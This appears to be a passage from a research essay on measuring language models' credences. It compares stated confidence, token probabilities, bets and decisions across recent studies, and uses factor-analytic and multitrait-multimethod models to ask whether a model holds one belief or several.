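*Look It Up* reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidence scores from two prompts, which seem to contradict these results. One prompt told GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence in the answer, and the other told them to accompany the answer with a confidence score. Enabling web search made little difference to the correlations. Kale first posted the study in November 2025, but the current version uses experiments from August 2026.

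These prompts are too similar to test whether different formats measure the same belief, but they do give a rough idea of the noise. If the two wordings measure the same thing equally well, their correlation is the reliability of a single answer, about 0.85. With that reliability for both formats, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 only to 0.29. In models like these, noise in the stated number could not explain a correlation as low as those from the small Qwen models. The ceiling also cannot have been severe, because two nearly constant columns would be unlikely to correlate this well.

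In their January 2026 paper, Xia and colleagues reported a robustness score of 0.913 for stated confidence across a more varied set of seven requests for confidence, compared with 0.986 when they reworded only the instruction to answer. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of 0.087 and 0.014. The researchers suggest that the scores differ because the reworded instruction usually produced the same answer, so the later request for confidence came after nearly the same text.

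Some of the 0.087 comes from converting phrases into numbers. The researchers used values from a survey of people, where "Highly likely" is 0.90 and "Almost certain" is 0.95, so no phrase can reach 1. A model that answers 1.00 to the five numerical requests and "Highly likely" to both requests for a phrase may hold the same belief throughout, but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.045, about half the observed average. A factor model would give the phrases their own switching points, which would remove this difference.

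### Saturated answers

Small models often report confidence near the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. On average, 91.7% of a model's readable percentages were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never went below 50. Token probabilities explained almost none of the variation in the percentages, with a median R² of 0.06 on held-out data.

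The few lower percentages carried some information. Correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones in 53% to 68% of pairs, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. Confidence averaged over the seven models also had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. Cacioli concludes that the models had information about individual questions that this way of asking did not bring out. The average supports that conclusion only for information the models share, because averaging their nearly constant ratings cancels much of what is specific to each model.

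Changing the format to ten ordered classes of confidence didn't help. The new prompt told the models to classify "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, and accuracy in five of the seven models fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. The models were no longer rating comparable answers, so a correlation between the two formats would have meant little. Cacioli always used the most probable next token, so the results contain no sampling noise but also can't be used to estimate it.

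Larger models can have the same problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that on one set of difficult exam questions, more than 98% of the confidence percentages Gemma 4 31B gave were 100. Another format did help in this case, since the model's ratings on a ten-step scale still varied with its later decision to give the answer or withhold it.

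### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) made the largest comparison of stated and token-based confidence in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They gave eight classification tasks to 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option. When they averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48 across combinations. Across the questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The second figure is the relevant one for a single model's credences, and it can't be explained by mixing models or tasks.

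Noise is also unlikely to explain the low correlation. Token probabilities involve no random draw, so their reliability over repetitions is 1. For noise alone to reduce a correlation of 0.60 to 0.135, the reliability of the stated ratings would have to be (0.135/0.60)², or about 0.05.

Narrow distributions are a better candidate explanation for the low correlations. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression that explained half the variation in these correlations, and the mean and spread of the confidence scores were more consistent predictors across their analyses than a model's family, version or type of training. Correlations were higher where the ratings were more spread out. The average correlation fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3, and the standard deviation of the ratings in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. In larger instruction-tuned models,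 the token probabilities were also close to 1, so both the ratings and the probabilities could have a ceiling. The regression doesn't prove that a wider spread would raise the correlation, since a model with more varied beliefs would also give more varied ratings.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found the largest gaps between stated and token-based confidence where a model's answers were often wrong and its token probability was spread over several options. A ceiling or a low loading would produce this pattern. A constant shift in stated confidence would produce the same gap in log-odds everywhere.

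Token probabilities also change with the prompt, so they aren't a fixed standard either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took existing answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the probability of exactly the same words after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from an average of 0.57 after the bare question to 0.76 after the original prompt, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

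Most of this shift came from the instruction. A model that normally answers a bare question with a full sentence may give a two-word answer a low probability even when its credence in that answer is high. The token probability then partly measures how natural the wording is. This problem is probably smaller for the option letters that Zhang and colleagues used.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities sometimes concern different answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered exam questions in African languages, and the prompts for the two measures led to the same option on only 73% of questions. On the other 27%, one measure might give the model's confidence in A and the other its confidence in C. This mismatch doesn't fully explain why stated confidence was worse calibrated, because it was still worse on the questions where both prompts led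 to the same option. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated.

### Evidence for different quantities

Kumaran has the strongest evidence that stated and token-based confidence measure different things. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the ten-step rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the median difference was 0.13 for the rating and 0.02 for token-based confidence. These scores depend only on how each measure ranks the answers, so the contrast can't be explained by the measures having different overall levels or differently shaped curves.

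Such a difference can arise even if the rating is only an estimate of correctness, because the model may withhold every answer with a low rating. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token-based confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer, but it barely predicted correctness. The model's internal state just after it answered, before it had seen the question about withholding, also predicted the decision. In Gemma 4, shifting that state along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers.

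Kumaran interprets stated confidence as readiness to commit to an answer rather than as an estimate of its correctness. But a credence that is often wrong would produce much the same pattern. If a model firmly believes a false answer, its rating and its decision will agree even though the answer is wrong. The result is therefore compatible with one latent belief behind ratings and decisions, as in the sixteen-prompt study, but it casts doubt on whether token probabilities measure the same belief.

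### Size, task and format

The studies differ in which explanations they can exclude.

| Study | Main result | Can exclude | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh, Kumar and Garg | Correlations of −0.07 to 0.25 between formats | Curve shape | Mixture of models, noise and ceiling combined, different quantities |
| *Look It Up* | Correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between wordings | Heavy noise, severe ceiling | Variation due to a shared format |
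| Xia and colleagues | More variation when the request for confidence changes | Sampling noise | Conversion of phrases, ceiling, different quantities |
| Cacioli | 91.7% of percentages at 95 or above | Sampling noise | Whatever the ceiling hides |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average correlation of 0.135 within tasks | Mixture of models or tasks; noise alone is unlikely | Ceiling, different quantities |
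| Kumaran | Ratings predict decisions better than correctness | Level and curve shape | A single but mistaken belief |

Part of the conflict comes from format. The high correlations are between two requests for a number on the same scale, and the lowest are between a saturated percentage and a decision. These comparisons can't show whether model size explains the rest, because they change both the format and the model, from a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters or fewer to the far more capable GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

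Xia and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because they put the same seven requests to models of different sizes. Larger models gave more consistent confidence. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble, especially when they had to choose a phrase by its letter. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between ratings and token probabilities rose with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned models.

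Even in capable models, confidence prompts can disagree with each other or fail to track correctness. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli had 20 models, most of them frontier systems of early 2026, answer 524 items. After each answer, the model kept or withdrew it and decided whether to bet on it. In four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older DeepSeek-R1, keeping an answer was not a useful sign that it was correct. For DeepSeek-R1 the correlation was −0.80, and it withdrew but still bet on 37% of its correct answers. A correlation that far below zero can't be noise, so the decisions contained a lot of information, but with the sign reversed, like a prompt with a negative loading. In 12 of the 20 models, decisions made before and after answering also gave inconsistent measures of the model's confidence, but the earlier decisions came from a separate set of 72 items,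 so the difference in task may explain the inconsistency.

The choice of task also affects how well prompts agree. Most of these studies ask how confident a model is in its own answer, which is usually the answer it considers most likely. This removes many low credences, and prompts correlate less when the cases differ less. Smolin and Wilder instead asked about fixed propositions, many of them unlikely, and let the model reason first. Prompts may also agree better on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across the eight tasks of Zhang and colleagues, correlation between prompts rose with accuracy, but the interval for this relation easily included zero.

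None of these studies tests both small and frontier models with the same varied prompt formats and collects repeated answers about a fixed set of propositions. Without that comparison, the low correlations are good evidence that a percentage from a small model is a poor indicator of belief, but much weaker evidence that the model has several beliefs about the same claim.

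## Models with several factors and what each implies about credence

When prompts in one format correlate more strongly with each other than with prompts in another format, a single factor can't reproduce the correlations, and a researcher has to add more factors. Different ways of adding them can support different conclusions about credence, even when they fit the data equally well.

A correlated-factor model gives each format its own factor. Each prompt loads only on the factor for its format, and the factors may correlate. A bifactor model has a general factor as well. As *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* explains, every observed variable then has two loadings, one on the general factor and one on the factor for its group. The general factor is uncorrelated with the group factors, and in the usual version the group factors are also uncorrelated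 with each other. For prompt j in format m, the equation is

y_j = ν_j + λ_j g + γ_j s_m + e_j

where g is the general factor, s_m is the format factor, and λ_j and γ_j are the prompt's loadings on them.

### Six prompts in two formats

Suppose a language model answers three verbal prompts and three betting prompts about each of many patients. The answers to each prompt have a variance of 1 and load 0.6 on the general factor and 0.6 on the factor for that prompt's format. The two factors explain 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of the variance and leave a residual of 0.28. Answers to two prompts in the same format correlate at 0.72 because they share both factors. Answers to a verbal prompt and a betting prompt share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.36.

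The sum of the six answers has a variance of 21.12, which divides as follows.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (6 × 0.6)² | 12.96 | 0.61 |
| Format factors | 2 × (3 × 0.6)² | 6.48 | 0.31 |
| Residuals | 6 × 0.28 | 1.68 | 0.08 |

The sum has a total reliability of 0.92, but the general factor accounts for only 0.61 of its variance. Psychometricians call the second figure omega-hierarchical, and *Plausible but Not Valid* describes it as the reliability of the general-factor score alone.

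In real questionnaires, total reliability can be much higher than omega-hierarchical. In *Structural validation of the Self-Compassion Scale with a German general population sample*, a bifactor model with separate factors for positive and negative items gave values of 0.94 and 0.42, though the model did not fit especially well. The gap isn't always so large. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* cites an omega-hierarchical of 0.81 for a questionnaire on psychological distress.

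Adding prompts raises omega-hierarchical only slightly unless they come in new formats. With the same loadings as before, using nine verbal prompts and nine bets raises it from 0.61 to 0.65, and no number of prompts in these two formats can raise it above 0.67. With 18 prompts split evenly across six formats, it is 0.83.

### Other factors behind the same correlations

A correlated-factor model reproduces this example's correlations exactly. If each prompt loads 0.85 (the square root of 0.72) on its format's factor and the two factors correlate at 0.5, prompts in the same format correlate at 0.72 and prompts in different formats at 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. Data from more patients would not help to choose between this model and the bifactor model, because both predict the same correlations. But the bifactor model suggests one credence distorted by two answering habits, while the correlated-factor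 model suggests two partly separate credences, one for talking and one for betting.

Other sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well. We can picture each prompt as an arrow of length 0.85. The verbal arrows all point one way, and the betting arrows point 60 degrees away from them. The correlation between two prompts is the product of their arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a verbal prompt and a betting prompt, the cosine is 0.5, so the correlation is about 0.36. The loadings are the arrows' coordinates, so they depend on where we draw the axes. Moving the axes while leaving the arrows in place, which is called rotation, changes the loadings but not the correlations.

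| Description | Loadings of verbal prompts | Loadings of bets |
|---|---|---|
| General factor, verbal factor, betting factor | 0.60, 0.60, 0 | 0.60, 0, 0.60 |
| Verbal factor and betting factor, correlated at 0.5 | 0.85, 0 | 0, 0.85 |
| Average of both formats, and the contrast between them | 0.73, 0.42 | 0.73, −0.42 |
| Verbal factor, and whatever is specific to bets | 0.85, 0 | 0.42, 0.73 |

The third description also has a general factor, but this one accounts for 0.92 of the variance of the sum, because the contrast between formats cancels when we add the six answers. The figure of 0.61 therefore depends on defining the general factor as only what the formats share. Statistical programs usually choose a rotation that gives each prompt few large loadings. This makes the output easier to read but is not evidence about how the language model works.

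The bifactor model can fit data that the correlated-factor model cannot. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment in Chinese compulsory education* discusses a second-order model, in which a higher factor explains the correlations between the group factors. This is a bifactor model restricted so that all items in a group have the same ratio of general loading to group loading. In the six-prompt example, all these ratios are 1. If one verbal prompt had a general loading of 0.7 and a group loading of 0.4, and another had the reverse, two correlated factors with one loading per prompt would no longer fit, but the bifactor model would.

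### Data that could decide

Adding formats gives more information. Two formats give only one correlation between format factors, here 0.5. A general factor could produce it by correlating at 0.71 with both format factors, or at 1.0 with the verbal factor and 0.5 with the betting factor. A third format removes this ambiguity. With four formats, the tetrad test for single prompts also works for whole formats. For example, the four formats could be stated numbers, ratings, bets and instructed decisions. If all six correlations between their factors are 0.5, the test's three products are equal at 0.25, as one general factor requires. If numbers and ratings correlate at 0.8, bets and decisions correlate at 0.8, and the other four correlations are 0.5, the products are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.25. One general factor can't explain these correlations, and the answers divide into statements (numbers and ratings)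 and actions (bets and decisions).

Another way is to measure credence in several propositions, using several formats for each. This is a multitrait-multimethod design, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The traits are credences in different propositions, and the methods are formats. Measurements of the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ, and more strongly than measurements of different traits. If different traits correlate too strongly when they share a method, the method is contributing to the scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) restates these criteria and applies versions of them to 56 AI benchmarks.

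*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the equation of the best-known factor model for such data. In words,

answer = intercept + trait loading × trait + method loading × method factor + residual

The model allows traits to correlate with each other, and method factors with each other, but assumes that traits and method factors are uncorrelated. Suppose that the six-prompt study also asked about heart failure, that all loadings are again 0.6, and that the credences in the two diseases correlate at 0.3 across patients. If the format factors are general habits, the correlations are as follows.

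| Pair of prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same format | 0.72 |
| Different diseases, same format | 0.47 |
| Same disease, different formats | 0.36 |
| Different diseases, different formats | 0.11 |

The format matters more than the disease here, which violates Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The pattern also answers the question that the six prompts left open, because a willingness to bet that carries over from kidney disease to heart failure looks like a habit. If the betting factor were instead a separate opinion about kidney disease, bets on the two diseases would correlate at only about 0.11. However, a model that gave more weight to age whenever it bet would overrate both diseases in old patients, which would look like a habit even though it concerns the risk of illness. Offering a bet on a coin toss alongside each patient's record would help distinguish this from a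 habit, since age has no bearing on the coin.

The most informative data would come from changing the evidence. Suppose a researcher adds a blood test result to each patient's record. If the result raises only the general factor, by one standard deviation, all six answers rise by 0.6. If there are two credences, the result might raise the verbal answers and leave the bets unchanged. Equal shifts after a single piece of evidence would prove little, because two credences can respond alike to the same test. The researcher should therefore try many kinds of evidence, such as blood tests, family history and a colleague's opinion. If there is one credence, the ratio of the verbal shift to the betting shift is the same for every kind of evidence, apart from ceiling effects and noise, so a ratio that varied with the kind of evidence would favour two credences.

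### One credence with format habits

A researcher can treat a format factor as a nuisance, and attribute one credence to the model, if the factor extends to unrelated propositions, does not respond to evidence, and carries no information about the truth beyond what the general factor carries. A factor that did carry such information would be hard to dismiss as a habit. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that no observation separates an agent with beliefs about an outcome from one whose preferences happen to follow features that predict it, so it defines belief to include any part of the agent's preferences that predicts the outcome. By this standard, a tendency to accept bets on patients who turn out to be ill is part of what the model believes, even if it could also be described as a taste for certain bets.

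The bifactor model also assumes that habits are unrelated to the belief. Hardy and colleagues, who fitted a bifactor model to AI benchmarks, doubt that human capabilities are separate in this way and note that nobody had tested the assumption for AI. In a table of beliefs, the assumption would fail if the language model leaned towards "Yes" mainly in cases it considered likely. The bifactor model would then count part of the yes-bias as belief.

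The evidence so far best supports attributing one credence to strong models that reason before answering, because Smolin and Wilder found that a second latent variable did not improve predictions. But a strong general factor does not show what the credence is about.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* shows why a dominant factor should be interpreted with caution. Fifty language models answered 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers. The first principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the second for 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the first component. None of the traits named in the questionnaires' titles explains this pattern. The researchers interpret the component partly as a readiness to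 claim inner experiences. People rated 289 items on six properties, including whether they concerned inner life and whether they were socially desirable. Agreement with items about inner life tended to go with a high score on the component, and agreement with socially desirable items went more clearly with a low one. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unknown.

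These results concern differences between models. A principal component also differs from a factor because it includes variance specific to single scores. In the six-prompt example, the first component accounts for 59% of the total variance, but the general factor explains only 36% of each prompt's variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction and predicts that the first component of benchmark scores will be a proxy for model size. Similarly, the factor shared by answers about kidney disease could be a general pessimism about patients' health. It would then predict answers about heart failure nearly as well, which is another reason to include more than one proposition.

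### What the model says and what it does

If stated numbers and ratings form one group and bets and decisions another, the credence we should attribute to the model depends on what we can learn about the truth from each group. In experiments by Yamin and colleagues, adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. For diabetes, almost all of the improvement came from Llama. Decisions still added information about the condition after the stated probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies, so a wrong scale does not fully explain the result. The gap between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions therefore varies with the subject as well as the model, and noise in the stated probabilities may account for some of it.

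If the decisions contain all the information about the patient that the reports do, and more, then one credence explains both, and the reports measure it badly. Two credences become plausible only if each group contains information that the other lacks even after many repetitions. For example, if the reports reflected the blood test and the decisions reflected the family history, neither group could be just a worse measure of what the other measures.

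In that situation it is safest to attribute a credence relative to a format, and psychometrics has a model for this. One method serves as the reference. As *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* describes it, the true scores on every other method are regressed on those of the reference method, and the residuals become method factors:

betting score = β₀ + β₁ × verbal score + betting-specific part

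This is the last description in the table of loadings. In the six-prompt example, the slope is 0.5 when both scores have a variance of 1, so the verbal score explains a quarter of the variance in the betting score. Taking bets as the reference would give the same figures, and the data can't show which choice is right. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* advises using as the reference the method that theory suggests is most valid or measures the construct most directly, or failing that, the most distinctive one. Someone who wants to predict what a medical system will do should take its decisions as the reference. Such data can support the claim "When it decides on screening, the model treats the disease as 30% likely", although the model may tell patients something else.

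A questionnaire should be checked against a different kind of behaviour, not just against another questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix that compares its own scale with a standard personality inventory. Both consist of self-reports, so a habit of self-description could make them agree. The gap between self-report and behaviour appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with ratings of what the models did.

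### The claim and the answer

Prompts about confidence often concern two things at once: whether a claim is plausible, and whether the model stands by it as its own answer. Kumaran considers two accounts of a model's confidence rating. In one, the rating is a noisy measurement of a truth signal, and the model withholds an answer when the rating is too low. In the other,

rating = truth signal + readiness to commit

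with the two parts unrelated. Token-based confidence served as a stand-in for the truth signal. If the first account were right, the part of the rating that it could not predict would be only noise, but that part scored a median of 0.64 for predicting withheld answers and 0.49 for correctness, where 0.5 is chance. The reverse calculation gave a different result. Token-based confidence, after removal of what it shared with the rating, still scored 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for withholding.

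The internal states of Gemma 4 showed a similar division. A classifier could use the state just after an answer to predict the later decision to withhold it with a score of 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. The directions for the two predictions were nearly at right angles.

If this account is right, it is natural to attribute to the model one credence in the claim and a separate readiness to commit to the answer. The readiness shouldn't be called a credence, because it adds almost no information about whether the claim is true once the truth signal is held fixed. The account's weak point is its use of token probabilities as a stand-in. In models that reason before answering, the ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than token-based confidence did in four of seven comparisons, so token probabilities can't be the standard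 for every model.

A more direct test is to change who gives the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, with the option presented either as the model's own answer or as a user's. The four ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged about 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. So a model's confidence in a claim depends partly on who is presented as making it, although it should depend only on the claim. If the bonus for the model's own answers were the same for every claim, a different intercept would account for it. A separate factor is needed only if the bonus varies from claim to claim, and totals averaged over questions can't show whether it does.

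### Contexts and personas

The factors may also differ between conversations. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same set of prompts twice, asking it to answer first as a cautious doctor and then as an insurance statistician. Across patients, answers to different formats correlate at 0.7 within each role, but answers to even the same prompt correlate at only 0.2 between roles. This would be evidence that the model has a separate credence in each role. Averaging over the roles would be like averaging two people's opinions and attributing the result to a third. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests something similar on a smaller scale, since about half the variation in a model's answers about one case depended on the preceding reasoning.

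If a role only shifts every answer by the same amount in log-odds, there is less reason to speak of separate opinions about each patient. The answers given in different roles then imply the same comparisons between patients but different rates of the disease.

Role-play is the main difficulty. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the models were also asked to answer as a typical human would. They then disagreed much less about some items on imagery, inner speech and empathy than they did in their ordinary answers. This is weak evidence that their beliefs about themselves had changed, because the instruction had changed the question. Answers given in a role are evidence of a separate credence only if the model's decisions in that role also fit them, and even those decisions could be part of the role-play. Asking the model to drop the role later in the same conversation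 would at least show whether it still gives the same opinion.

### No common factor, and imprecise credence

Sometimes there may be no credence to attribute. A model might write "90%" for almost every patient, rate patients by the length of their records and accept bets on anyone over 60. Each kind of answer would be predictable, but none would help predict the others. Saying that the model has a credence would then add nothing to a list of these habits. Several bets that correlate only with one another would not change this, since one rule about age could produce them all. To show that a model is like this, a researcher has to find correlations near zero between its different kinds of answers, after ruling out noise and ceiling effects. The low correlations between formats in small models do not yet meet that standard.

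Some philosophers describe an unsettled belief by a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.6, and call it an imprecise credence. If a model's answers about a patient run from 0.2 to 0.6 across prompts, that range is not enough to show that its credence is imprecise. The range depends on the choice of prompts, and a researcher can widen it by adding a badly biased one. A precise credence of 0.4 would produce the same range if the prompts had different intercepts. The answers also would not vary at all if the model had an imprecise credence but always reported its midpoint.

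Imprecision should show up within one format. An agent with an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.6 may refuse an even bet on the disease and also refuse an even bet against it. An agent with a precise credence of 0.4 that gives losses twice the weight of gains will also refuse both, because it takes an even bet on the disease only if its credence is above 0.67 and an even bet against it only if its credence is below 0.33. To distinguish the two agents, the researcher has to vary the odds and compare cases. The agent that dislikes losses refuses both bets over a range of odds that is 1.39 wide in log-odds in every case. For the agent with imprecise credences, the range should be wide when there is little evidence and disappear for a fair coin.

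### Counting dimensions inside the network

Researchers can also look for the number of dimensions in a model's internal states. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, together with a correct or an incorrect answer. They then used a classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect answers by the model's internal state, using only the few directions most closely related to correctness. The classifier did best with two to eight directions, and extra directions made it worse.

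This does not mean that a model has up to eight credences in a claim. The classifier with a single direction ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 72% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model, and using the best number of directions added only 2 to 7 percentage points. Cho and colleagues also warn that the individual directions have no meaning, because the method determines the space only up to rotation.

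One study searched five models for the dimensions that matter causally by swapping parts of the internal states between correct and incorrect answers. The best results came with one to five dimensions, and using only one always scored within about 0.01 of the best. The swaps used stored internal states and checked only whether a classifier's output changed, so they did not test how many dimensions the models' own answers depend on. In a separate experiment with six models, pushing the internal state along one direction did change the answers, moving the error rate by 3 to 10 percentage points.

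The study's paraphrase control added openings to the answers but did not reword them. It used one model, Qwen2-7B, and five versions of each answer: the original and four with an added opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". Correctness accounted for about 17 times as much variance as the choice of version, and a classifier trained on original answers scored 0.926 on the altered answers to new questions. These openings therefore had little effect. Because the control did not vary the format of the question, it can't show whether the model uses the same directions for a yes-or-no question, a percentage and a bet. The directions do seem to depend on the material, since classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions, where guessing would score 0.50.

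## What else a common factor could be, and what would make it a credence

Even if one factor fits a language model's answers about kidney disease, and a researcher finds no sign of a second, that factor might not be a degree of belief. Any property of the cases that moves all the answers together produces a common factor, and the fit is equally good whatever that property is.

Adding more prompts that correlate with the old ones doesn't show that the common factor is a credence. Sühr and colleagues describe the same circularity in AI benchmarks. A new benchmark for intelligence may correlate with older ones, but if the older ones only measured how much computation went into training, the correlation is evidence against the new one as a measure of intelligence. Following the psychologist Paul Meehl, they ask researchers to test a claim about what a benchmark measures with predictions that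 would probably fail if the claim were false.

### Evidence, familiarity and wording

Every prompt about a patient contains the same medical record, so the factor may only summarise the evidence in that record. The model would state higher probabilities, give higher ratings and accept more bets for older patients even if it worked out each answer from scratch. One could reply that a belief should track the evidence, since a factor unrelated to the patients' age and blood pressure would be a poor candidate for a belief about their kidneys.

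The reply is correct, but a medical risk formula also tracks the evidence, and its output is not the model's belief. Errors help distinguish the model's own assessment from the correct risk. Suppose the answers to two prompts, in log-odds, are each the sum of the patient's correct log-odds (variance 1.0), an error common to both prompts (variance 0.2) and separate noise (variance 0.3). The answers correlate at 1.2/1.5 = 0.80. Among patients with the same correct risk, they still correlate at 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. This second correlation would be zero if the answers had only the correct risk in common. Common errors are therefore a sign that the factor contains the model's own assessment.

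This test would find nothing in a model that assessed every patient correctly, because the model's belief would equal the correct risk. In that case, the researcher can compare patients who have the same factor value for different reasons, such as age in one and diabetes in the other. If one belief governs the answers, the model should answer every prompt the same way for both patients, apart from noise. If the model uses the record differently for each prompt, some answers will differ.

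On questions of fact, the factor may reflect how familiar the topic is. A model may sound confident about topics that were common in its training data and hesitant about obscure ones. When every prompt asks how sure the model is of its own answer, familiarity is hard to separate from belief, because models usually know more about familiar topics. False claims about familiar topics separate the two. A belief factor should put "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at opposite ends of the scale, while a familiarity factor would put them close together. Pairing a statement with its negation also does this.

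*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also looks at related facts, and counts a belief as structured, rather than isolated, if the model consistently gets both the target fact and the related facts right. For example, a model that had only memorised the sentence about Canberra might not know which city the Australian parliament meets in. But the score depends on correct answers, so a well-connected set of false beliefs would not count as structured.

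Shared wording could produce a common factor even when the prompt templates are very different, because each template contains the same description of the case. A model might react to the phrase "chronic kidney disease" more than to the patient's condition. To check this, a researcher can describe every case in two ways and estimate the factor separately from each description. The two estimates should agree within their margin of error if the factor is a belief about the patient. If the wording produces the factor, answers will correlate strongly between prompts that use the same description and weakly between prompts that use different ones.

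### Answers that influence one another

Some psychologists explain correlated symptoms without any latent variable. In a network model of depression, poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration, so the symptoms occur together although no single condition causes them all. A language model's answers in a conversation can affect later ones in the same way, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

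Such influence can imitate a factor perfectly. Suppose a model states a probability and then answers three more prompts in the same conversation. Each later answer depends only on the stated probability and correlates with it at 0.8, so the later answers correlate with one another at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. All three tetrad products are 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512, exactly as the one-factor model requires. But the factor is just the stated probability. The loadings would reveal this, since the stated probability would have a standardised loading of

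√(0.8 × 0.8 / 0.64) = 1

and no residual. If the researcher changed the order of the prompts, the loading of 1 would move to whichever prompt came first. A chain, in which each answer depends only on the one just before it, would be easier to detect. Its tetrad products would be 0.64, 0.41 and 0.41, so the one-factor model would not fit.

Separate conversations rule out this kind of influence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show how much difference they make. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that are each fair by the model's probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the only two possible outcomes. Two tickets, each paying 1 if its outcome happens, would then have fair prices of 0.6 and 0.5. Buying both would cost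 1.10, but exactly one would pay out, for a certain loss of 0.10.

When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between conversations to the lack of a persistent common representation, but noise could explain some of it, since two stated probabilities with small random errors will rarely add up to exactly 1. Consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of belief, because the model can subtract its previous answer from 1.

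### Coherence between propositions

A factor model doesn't require coherence. It gives each proposition its own value, and none of its equations connects the value for "rain tomorrow" with the value for "rain tomorrow and the day after". The factor scores could therefore fit every answer and still violate the laws of probability.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, added those connections for human judgments. In their internal approach, a person has coherent probabilities that elicitation distorts. They compare the coherent probabilities to true scores in test theory, and the stated probabilities to observed scores. They also compare the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite obey the laws of geometry, and who has to find the consistent map that fits them best.

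In one of their examples, a meteorologist gives a probability of 0.4 for rain on day one, 0.8 for rain on day two if day one is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both days. Coherence requires the last number to be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The least-squares method looks for a probability a of rain on day one, and a probability b of rain on day two after a wet day one, that minimise

(a − 0.4)² + (b − 0.8)² + (ab − 0.2)²

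With these equal weights, a is about 0.347, b is about 0.776, and the probability of rain on both days is about 0.269.

The figure for both days is roughly a weighted average of the direct statement, 0.2, and the indirect estimate, 0.32. If every statement has an error variance of σ², the indirect estimate has an error variance of about (0.8² + 0.4²)σ² = 0.8σ². Weighting both by the inverse of their variances gives

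(0.2/1 + 0.32/0.8) / (1/1 + 1/0.8) = 0.267

This average has 2.25 times the precision (inverse variance) of a single statement, so asking about related propositions improves the measurement in much the same way as adding prompts.

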